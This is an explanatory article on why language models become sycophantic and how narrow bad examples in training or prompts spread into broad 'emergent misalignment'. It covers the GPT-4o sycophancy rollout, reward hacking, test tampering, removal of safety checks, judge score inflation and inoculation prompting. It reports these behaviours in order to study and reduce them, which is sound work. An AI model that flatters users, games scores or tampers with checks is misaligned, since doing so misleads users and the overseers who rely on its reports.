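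The pre-release tests didn't catch the problem. Standard evaluations looked good, and the users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. A trial that measures whether users like a model is unlikely to detect that the model pleases them too much, because the trial has the same bias as the training signal.

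The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday night OpenAI had changed the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when trial results look good.

Shapira and colleagues expect more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because someone who believes a false claim will tend to rate an answer that repeats it as correct. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings come from users judging answers to their own prompts, but nobody has yet tested the conjecture directly. OpenAI's account is also plausible, but it isn't based on a controlled experiment, because the company changed several things at once.

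### Sycophancy without human ratings

Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of its reinforcement learning, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning must have contributed. Earlier evidence on base models conflicts. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. But *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that an instruction-tuned version of Google's PaLM-8B repeated users' opinions 26% more often than the base model. In *When Large Language Models contradict humans?* (2023), versions of Falcon and Orca 2 without reward-based training mostly disagreed with users.

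Yao and colleagues explain much of this conflict by separating two behaviours. They gave 13 versions of open models from five families multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B". For each question, they measured the model's *lead* (the log-odds of its own answer over the suggested one) and the *push* (how much the claim reduced that lead). The answer changes only if the push exceeds the lead.

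Suppose a customer insists that the returns limit is 60 days when it is 30. A base model starts with a lead of 1 in log-odds for the right answer, which is a probability of 73% if we count only these two answers. The customer's claim reduces the lead by 1.5, so the probability falls to 38% and the model's answer changes. A trained model starts with a lead of 5, or 99%. The claim reduces this lead by 3, twice as much, but the probability is still 88% and the answer stays the same. Counting changed answers would make the trained model look less sycophantic.

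Post-training made the models' leads two to twenty times larger but usually changed their accuracy by only a few points. A model with a larger lead is harder to talk out of its answer, whether that answer is right or wrong.

Every base model already shifted its answers towards claims in the prompt, and a professor's claim had more effect than an unreliable stranger's. Ten comparisons of this kind, each run on four datasets and five pairs of models, gave 200 cases. In 196 of them, the same claim had the stronger effect on both the base model and the version trained from it. Much of the effect was priming, since just stating that "B" was one of the options had at least half the effect of a professor endorsing it.

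When a user responded to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the three base models that Yao and colleagues could test mostly kept their answers. Released models typically abandoned more than half of the answers they held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. When the user instead named a different answer, trained models switched to it on 61–100% of questions, compared with 12–52% when the same claim came before the question.

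This fault comes from post-training, but not only from human preferences. In the Tülu 3 family, the version post-trained only with supervised fine-tuning gave in most, and DPO reduced the problem. In OLMo 2, each stage made it worse. One possible cause is that fine-tuning examples show assistants politely accepting corrections. These experiments used multiple-choice questions without reasoning, mainly on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so newer assistants may behave differently.

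Post-training can also make models more resistant to pressure. In debates from *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini held its position for an average of 4.97 out of 5 turns. In the same study, base models usually held out longer than instruction-tuned ones against pressure to adopt unethical views, but there was no clear difference when a question contained a false assumption.

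### Faults that prompts share

Prompting a base model may therefore avoid some of the deference that post-training adds, but the model will still defer to the text it is given. Information about the user can increase this deference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a user profile directly before a question and found that inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. It also rose after earlier conversation that revealed a persona, even if the persona belonged to someone else. Long analytical text with no personal content slightly reduced it, so context length was not the cause.

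Models also copy mistakes from demonstrations, as the experiments with flipped labels and mismatched answers showed. If one of the support company's examples gives an outdated time limit, nothing in the prompt marks it as a mistake. Staff can find the error by reading the prompt, which is much easier than spotting a bias in thousands of ratings.

Prompts can even lead a model to game a score. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 revise 23 college application essays. One copy, the judge, gave each draft a score and written feedback, and another rewrote the essay in response. The researchers repeated this five times, and three people independently rated each draft on the same rubric.

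With no change to any weights, the judge's scores rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. When a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 scored the drafts one at a time, without seeing the earlier exchange, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The problem therefore came more from the history that the judge shared with the writer than from using a model as a judge. When the judge and writer saw different amounts of that history, the gap between the judge and the human raters was no longer statistically significant. GPT-4 showed the same problem to a lesser extent.

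This differs from over-optimisation against a fixed reward model because the judge's standards shifted along with the essays. A company that uses this kind of loop to improve its replies can reduce the risk by having a fresh copy of the model do the final scoring and checking some replies by hand.

The score can also reward the wrong thing even when the judge stays the same. Pan and colleagues describe a separate 2024 experiment in which a model revised tweets to get more engagement and made them more toxic. *Honesty to Subterfuge* reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could learn to exploit flaws in how a task was specified just by reflecting on their earlier attempts in the context. In *COBALT* (2026), recent models that received feedback from faulty software tests often changed correct programs to suit the tests. Training on deliberately corrupted feedback reduced this but did not eliminate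 it.

Best-of-n sampling doesn't change any weights either, yet Gao and colleagues' gold score fell with it too. In all these cases, something selects or revises answers according to an imperfect score. A fixed prompt that nobody has tuned against a score avoids that pressure, but the model still defers to its context.

### Human ratings and automatic graders

Automatic graders lead to different faults from human ratings. Optimising a model to pass software tests doesn't directly reward flattery, but the model may exploit gaps in the tests, as Xiaomi's agents did when they downloaded a published fix. Shapira and colleagues point out that a verifier that rewards the wrong answers has a faulty specification, which the developer can correct. But a reward model that favours agreement may accurately reflect what raters chose, in which case fitting it more closely to the same ratings won't help.

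A language model that grades against a written rubric can have both kinds of fault. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values that might lead such a grader to reward agreement, including empathy and social harmony. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on rubrics that emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasise these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. Values chosen at random had effects in both directions, so the experiment shows only that a rubric can cause sycophancy, not that rubrics usually do. Replacing human raters with a model doesn't prevent sycophancy if the rubric rewards agreement as a form of kindness.

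### What reduces these faults

A limit on KL divergence can stop training before the gold score falls, but it doesn't make the reward model more accurate. When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the gold score at a given divergence stayed the same, so the penalty worked much like ending training early. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings. To know where to stop, a developer also needs fresh human ratings or another measure that training has not optimised.

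Better ratings address the cause more directly. To estimate how much they could help, Sharma and colleagues asked a model to write sycophantic replies and then picked the best of 4,096. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the replies chosen by Claude 2's reward model were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always prefers the truth. But human raters without internet access became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. More ratings of the same kind would therefore leave many mistakes uncorrected, and raters may need expert knowledge or fact-checking tools. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative raters and a better balance of valid and invalid claims in the data.

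Another option is to use an *ensemble* of reward models and give each answer their average or lowest score. If one model overrates an odd phrase and the others don't, taking the lowest score removes the advantage. An ensemble can't correct a preference that all its models learned from the same raters. If each of five models adds 0.5 points for agreeing with the user, the average score also includes those 0.5 points.

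Developers can also target sycophancy directly. When researchers added a request for truthful answers to the start of the dialogue that Claude 2's reward model scored, its choices became less sycophantic without retraining. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty on agreement that stops RLHF from increasing agreement, which is $\beta \log(m_1/m_0)$ whenever that is positive. In the example with the charming reply, at $\beta = 0.5$, a penalty of 0.86 points brings agreement back from 85% to 50%.

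They have not tested this penalty in training, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy in best-of-n sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement with false claims, and a policy may learn to exploit the detector's errors as well. It also returns the model only to its earlier level of agreement, which may already be too high.

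Supervised fine-tuning can help too. In the 2023 study of PaLM, a short round of training on synthetic examples made models repeat users' opinions up to 10% less often on questions without a correct answer. Large enough models also stopped agreeing with users who endorsed obviously wrong sums.

Prompts have a mixed record as a remedy. OpenAI's change to its system prompt helped within hours, but an automated search with GEPA found no prompt that brought Qwen3-8B's endorsements of users' actions closer to people's judgements. OpenAI promised changes to both training and system prompts in its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A useful test of any of these remedies for the support company would include customers who are right as well as customers who are wrong, because a model that never changes its answer would pass if every objection were mistaken.

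## How far does bad behaviour spread from a few narrow examples?

Sycophancy can develop because raters or graders reward the wrong answers. Narrow bad examples, either in training or in the prompt, can also lead to broad bad behaviour, which is called *emergent misalignment*. Suppose some of the support company's 500 old replies contained lies about customers' right to a refund. A model trained on them would probably lie about refunds too. With emergent misalignment, it might also recommend fraud to someone who asks how to make money.

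### Fine-tuning on insecure code

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code and answers to them. Every answer contained a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. It praised Nazis, for example, and gave dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that it gave such answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the questions resembled coding tasks.

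Betley and colleagues used two control datasets to narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other had the same insecure code, but the users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset caused broad misalignment in the original tests, so the researchers suggested that the apparent intention behind the code matters.

The Bayesian account of in-context learning gives a rough explanation of why bad behaviour might spread from a few narrow examples. Suppose a malicious assistant is 50 times as likely as a helpful one to write insecure code that nobody requested, and the odds that the assistant is malicious start at 1 to 10,000. Three such examples raise the odds to 12.5 to 1, a probability of about 93%. If the user asked for insecure code, both assistants would write it, so the examples don't change the odds. Fine-tuning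 doesn't strictly follow Bayes' rule, but it may similarly favour whatever character best explains the examples.

Training examples with a harmless purpose can still cause misalignment, though. When Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the teaching examples, it behaved well on ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions also mentioned preparing class materials. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

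Broad misalignment does not require training on code either. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set caused broad misalignment, and subtle mistakes caused slightly more than obvious ones. When they mixed good and bad answers, 25% bad health advice was enough to cause mild misalignment, while insecure code had to make up 75% of the data.

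To find out what had changed inside the model, researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal vectors into simpler features. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. The model had apparently learned to imitate such characters in pretraining, and fine-tuning on bad advice made it more likely to imitate them.

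### How much the effect varies

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models on a common scale. They fine-tuned each on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, leaving out test questions from the same domain as the training data. If a model shows a behaviour at rate $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ afterwards, its score is

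$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

This is the increase as a share of the largest possible increase. A rise from 0% to 50% scores 0.5, and so does a rise from 60% to 80%.

Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. The two newest models had the lowest scores, but this may not mean newer models are safer. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA, which left much of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture unchanged. The other new model, Gemma-4-31B, averaged 0.079 but scored 0.425 for deception.

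Twelve of the 13 cases included comparison models trained on the same prompts with good answers. These models' scores stayed near zero, so the bad answers caused the change, not fine-tuning itself. However, each combination was trained only once. The model with the highest score also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may have been ordinary mistakes.

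Betley and colleagues' original eight-question test can miss the effect. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers on that test, yet the score for discrimination was 0.18.

### Harmless examples

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when every example is harmless. According to Wang and colleagues, a 2023 study by Qi and others found that models refused fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning on a very small number of harmless examples in which the assistant always obeyed. Ordinary instruction data could have the same effect. This differs from emergent misalignment because the model complies with more harmful requests but doesn't volunteer harmful advice to people who ask for something else.

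One likely reason is that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Suppose a model opens with a refusal in response to 97% of harmful requests. The support company's 500 replies all begin by helping the customer. If training on them multiplied the odds of a helpful opening by 50, the model would refuse only 39% of those harmful requests. The company should therefore test the model's refusals before and after fine-tuning, even if it has checked every example.

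Harmless data can also amplify existing faults. Wang and colleagues studied a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request, and which gave misaligned answers 7% of the time. Fine-tuning it on harmless human-written data, or on examples of cheating in coding tests, as much as tripled that rate. The additional misaligned answers were mostly of the same few kinds as before, and the researchers don't know whether other models would react the same way.

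Some data that looks harmless can cause emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers expressing unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became somewhat misaligned on unrelated questions, but training on popular tastes did not have this effect. Checking each example for harmful content would not have identified the data as a risk.

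### Reinforcement learning and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning can cause emergent misalignment too, even though the model gets only a score for each answer. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with graders that rewarded wrong answers about code, health, law or car maintenance, and it became broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona".

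The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training. Prior safety training had made little difference in supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers, and if it rarely gives harmful ones, the grader has few to reward.

A developer is unlikely to reward bad advice on purpose but may well reward cheating by accident. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Wang and colleagues examined a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to tamper with the tests for its code in about 80% of attempts. It gave no misaligned answers on their main test. But it was more likely than a model trained with a stricter grader to answer confidently when a question required tools it didn't have, and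 to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task.

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in a realistic reinforcement learning pipeline. Dubiński and colleagues report that models which learned to cheat became more broadly misaligned. After Anthropic gave them RLHF safety training on prompts that resembled ordinary chats, the models behaved well in chat tests, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained on some tests of *agentic* tasks, in which a model takes actions over several steps. The safety training therefore worked mainly in situations like those it covered.

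In the Anthropic study, researchers also told the model during training that cheating was allowed. This reduced the misalignment by 75–90%, and Anthropic has since begun using the technique to train Claude. When cheating was permitted, learning to cheat had less effect on how the models behaved elsewhere, much as training on insecure code did less damage when the code was requested for teaching.

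### Eight harmful answers in a prompt

A few examples in a prompt can have a similar effect without any training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested this mainly on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each prompt contained eight harmful answers about personal finance or extreme sports. One version presented the answers as demonstrations of an assistant replying to users, while the other presented them word for word as excerpts from documents to consult.

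After each prompt, the model answered one of 64 questions. Liu and colleagues repeated this with ten separate sets of eight harmful answers for each subject, so every percentage below comes from 640 responses:

| Subject of the harmful answers | Misaligned after demonstrations | Misaligned after documents | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 30.6% | 0.6% | 30.0 |
| Extreme sports | 32.3% | 0.8% | 31.6 |

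The gap was positive for all ten sets in both subjects. Some of the 64 questions touched on money or physical danger, so Liu and colleagues also looked at the 35 unrelated to either. Demonstrations still led to misaligned answers to these questions 28.6% of the time for finance and 31.4% for sports, compared with just over 1% for documents. When someone asked about feeling isolated after moving abroad, for example, the model advised them to cut off all contact with friends and family at home.

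Claude Opus 4.8 judged the responses, and two people checked 320 of them without knowing which prompt had produced each one. A third person settled the few disagreements. The rates based on the human judgements were 31.3% with demonstrations and 0% with documents for finance, and 26.3% and 1.3% for sports, so the gap is not an artefact of the automatic judge.

A further experiment, using one set of financial answers, showed that the question-and-answer layout was not responsible:

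| Presentation of the eight answers | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as bad examples | 0% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Documents, with an instruction to continue in their style | 68.0% |
| Log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| Log, with an instruction to continue in its style | 52.3% |

When Liu and colleagues kept the instruction but replaced the harmful documents with safe ones of the same length, the model continued in the style of the safe documents and gave no misaligned answers. So the prompt had to contain harmful behaviour and present it as something to continue. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the misaligned answers could be ordinary instruction-following, since a model that follows a request to imitate reckless advice will give reckless advice.

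The gap was smaller in Grok 4.1, at 10.9 points for finance. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers in a smaller test, which had only 16 questions and 32 responses for each type of prompt. A model that gives misaligned answers 5% of the time would still have about a one-in-five chance of giving none in 32 tries, so the test rules out an effect as large as Gemini's but not a small one. Older open models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed no consistent gap, mostly because they refused or became incoherent.

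In a test with one set of financial examples, Gemini's share of misaligned responses fell from about 40% with two to eight demonstrations to 8% with 64, as the model refused more often. But long runs of demonstrations can weaken trained refusals in some models, so developers can't assume that a longer prompt is safer.

Fine-tuning on similar subjects has produced rates in the same range. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers 34.5% of the time after fine-tuning on bad financial advice and 27.3% after bad sports advice. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because the models, questions and scoring all differed. No study here has given the same model the same harmful examples by both methods, so it isn't known which method spreads bad behaviour further.

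### Inoculation prompting

The instruction that Anthropic used is an example of *inoculation prompting*. The developer trains the model on examples with an added instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues demonstrated this by training a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered new questions in English.

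The same approach also reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, on reward hacking and on unpopular tastes, each time with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without that prompt, the models were far less misaligned than models trained in the usual way, but they had learned the narrow behaviour in the examples. A prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked, but a very similar one that did not mention errors failed.

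Tan and colleagues think inoculation works by making the bad examples less surprising. In supervised fine-tuning, the push on the target token's logit is 1 minus the token's current probability. If a normal assistant gives a token of insecure code a probability of 0.05, the push is 0.95. If the system prompt raises that probability to 0.6, the push is 0.4, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general character.

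Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), gives a simple mathematical model of this idea. In it, an instruction fully prevents the spread if it makes the model show the bad trait before fine-tuning at least as strongly as fine-tuning would reward. The instruction should also bring out any good trait in the same data as little as possible, because otherwise the model won't learn that trait either.

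Inoculation can leave the bad behaviour tied to particular prompts. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with insecure code and found that the inoculated model became misaligned under harmless system prompts, such as one that called it a direct and honest assistant, while the original GPT-4.1 did not. In another experiment, they used examples that had made GPT-4.1 call itself Hitler in response to 31% of questions in a certain format. After inoculation, the model almost never did this when it had no system prompt, but it did so nearly 100% of the time when given the inoculation prompt. Even an instruction never to adopt an unexpected character could bring the persona back.

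These triggers were weaker when the training resembled Anthropic's. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. When later given the inoculation prompt, it gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if the training answers came from another model and 11.6% if they were its own. Training on written reasoning also weakened the triggers. These effects may partly explain why inoculation worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, where models learn from their own attempts and reason before answering. Anthropic also tested its models without the inoculation prompt, so the tests would not have shown how the models behave when the prompt is used again.

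*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves inoculation to *midtraining*, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. This stopped harmful behaviour from spreading but let harmless styles such as poetry carry over. Ordinary inoculation prompting worked better, however.

### Finding and removing the cause

If bad demonstrations in the prompt cause the bad behaviour, the company can delete them, whereas the effects of training persist. Sometimes adding an instruction is enough. When Liu and colleagues used a system message to instruct Gemini to treat the harmful text as untrusted evidence, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 40–56% to zero in 105 responses. They did not test this against attackers who adapt to the message.

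However, many people can add text to a model's context. A support assistant may read customers' messages, web pages, search results and records of its own earlier replies, possibly without anyone at the company checking the combined text first. In another test, Liu and colleagues had Gemini answer questions about extreme sports using a search system whose documents were half harmful. Gemini gave unsafe answers 2.6% of the time when the prompt presented the results as evidence, and 54.5% of the time when it presented them as behaviour to follow. Grok ignored harmful patterns in tool output much better than Gemini did, so models differ in how much it protects them that a harmful text comes from a tool.

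Developers have more control over training than over prompts, because outsiders can't change the weights just by sending a message. But training data often comes from suppliers, users or the public web, and the effects of a bad example can be hard to detect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations. Its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when the system prompt included an instruction to put answers in a code template. They call this *conditional misalignment*. In a similar experiment with recipes, a model that had learned to poison only fish dishes gave misaligned answers to questions about fishing trips and the maritime industry.

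Inspecting a model's internals can reveal some of what tests miss. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the feature for morally dubious characters became more active when just 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model still gave no misaligned answers. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that fine-tuning affected only 7–27% of features and weakened some related to refusals and crisis support. But most of the features with the largest changes had no obvious connection to safety, so someone still has to work out which ones matter. Inspection also requires access to the model's internal vectors, which a company using a commercial service doesn't usually have.

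Further fine-tuning can reverse much of the misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 small training steps, its rate of misaligned answers was 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, reducing the rate to 0.5%.

Good results on ordinary questions may again be misleading. After Dubiński and colleagues trained a similar model on 10,000 examples of good conversation, it gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test, but it still gave them 0.4% of the time with the code template. The rate with that template had been far higher before the repair, and was zero in the original model. Such triggers tend to resemble the training data, so when the support company checks a fine-tuned model, it should include questions worded like its customers' messages,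 even on subjects unrelated to support.
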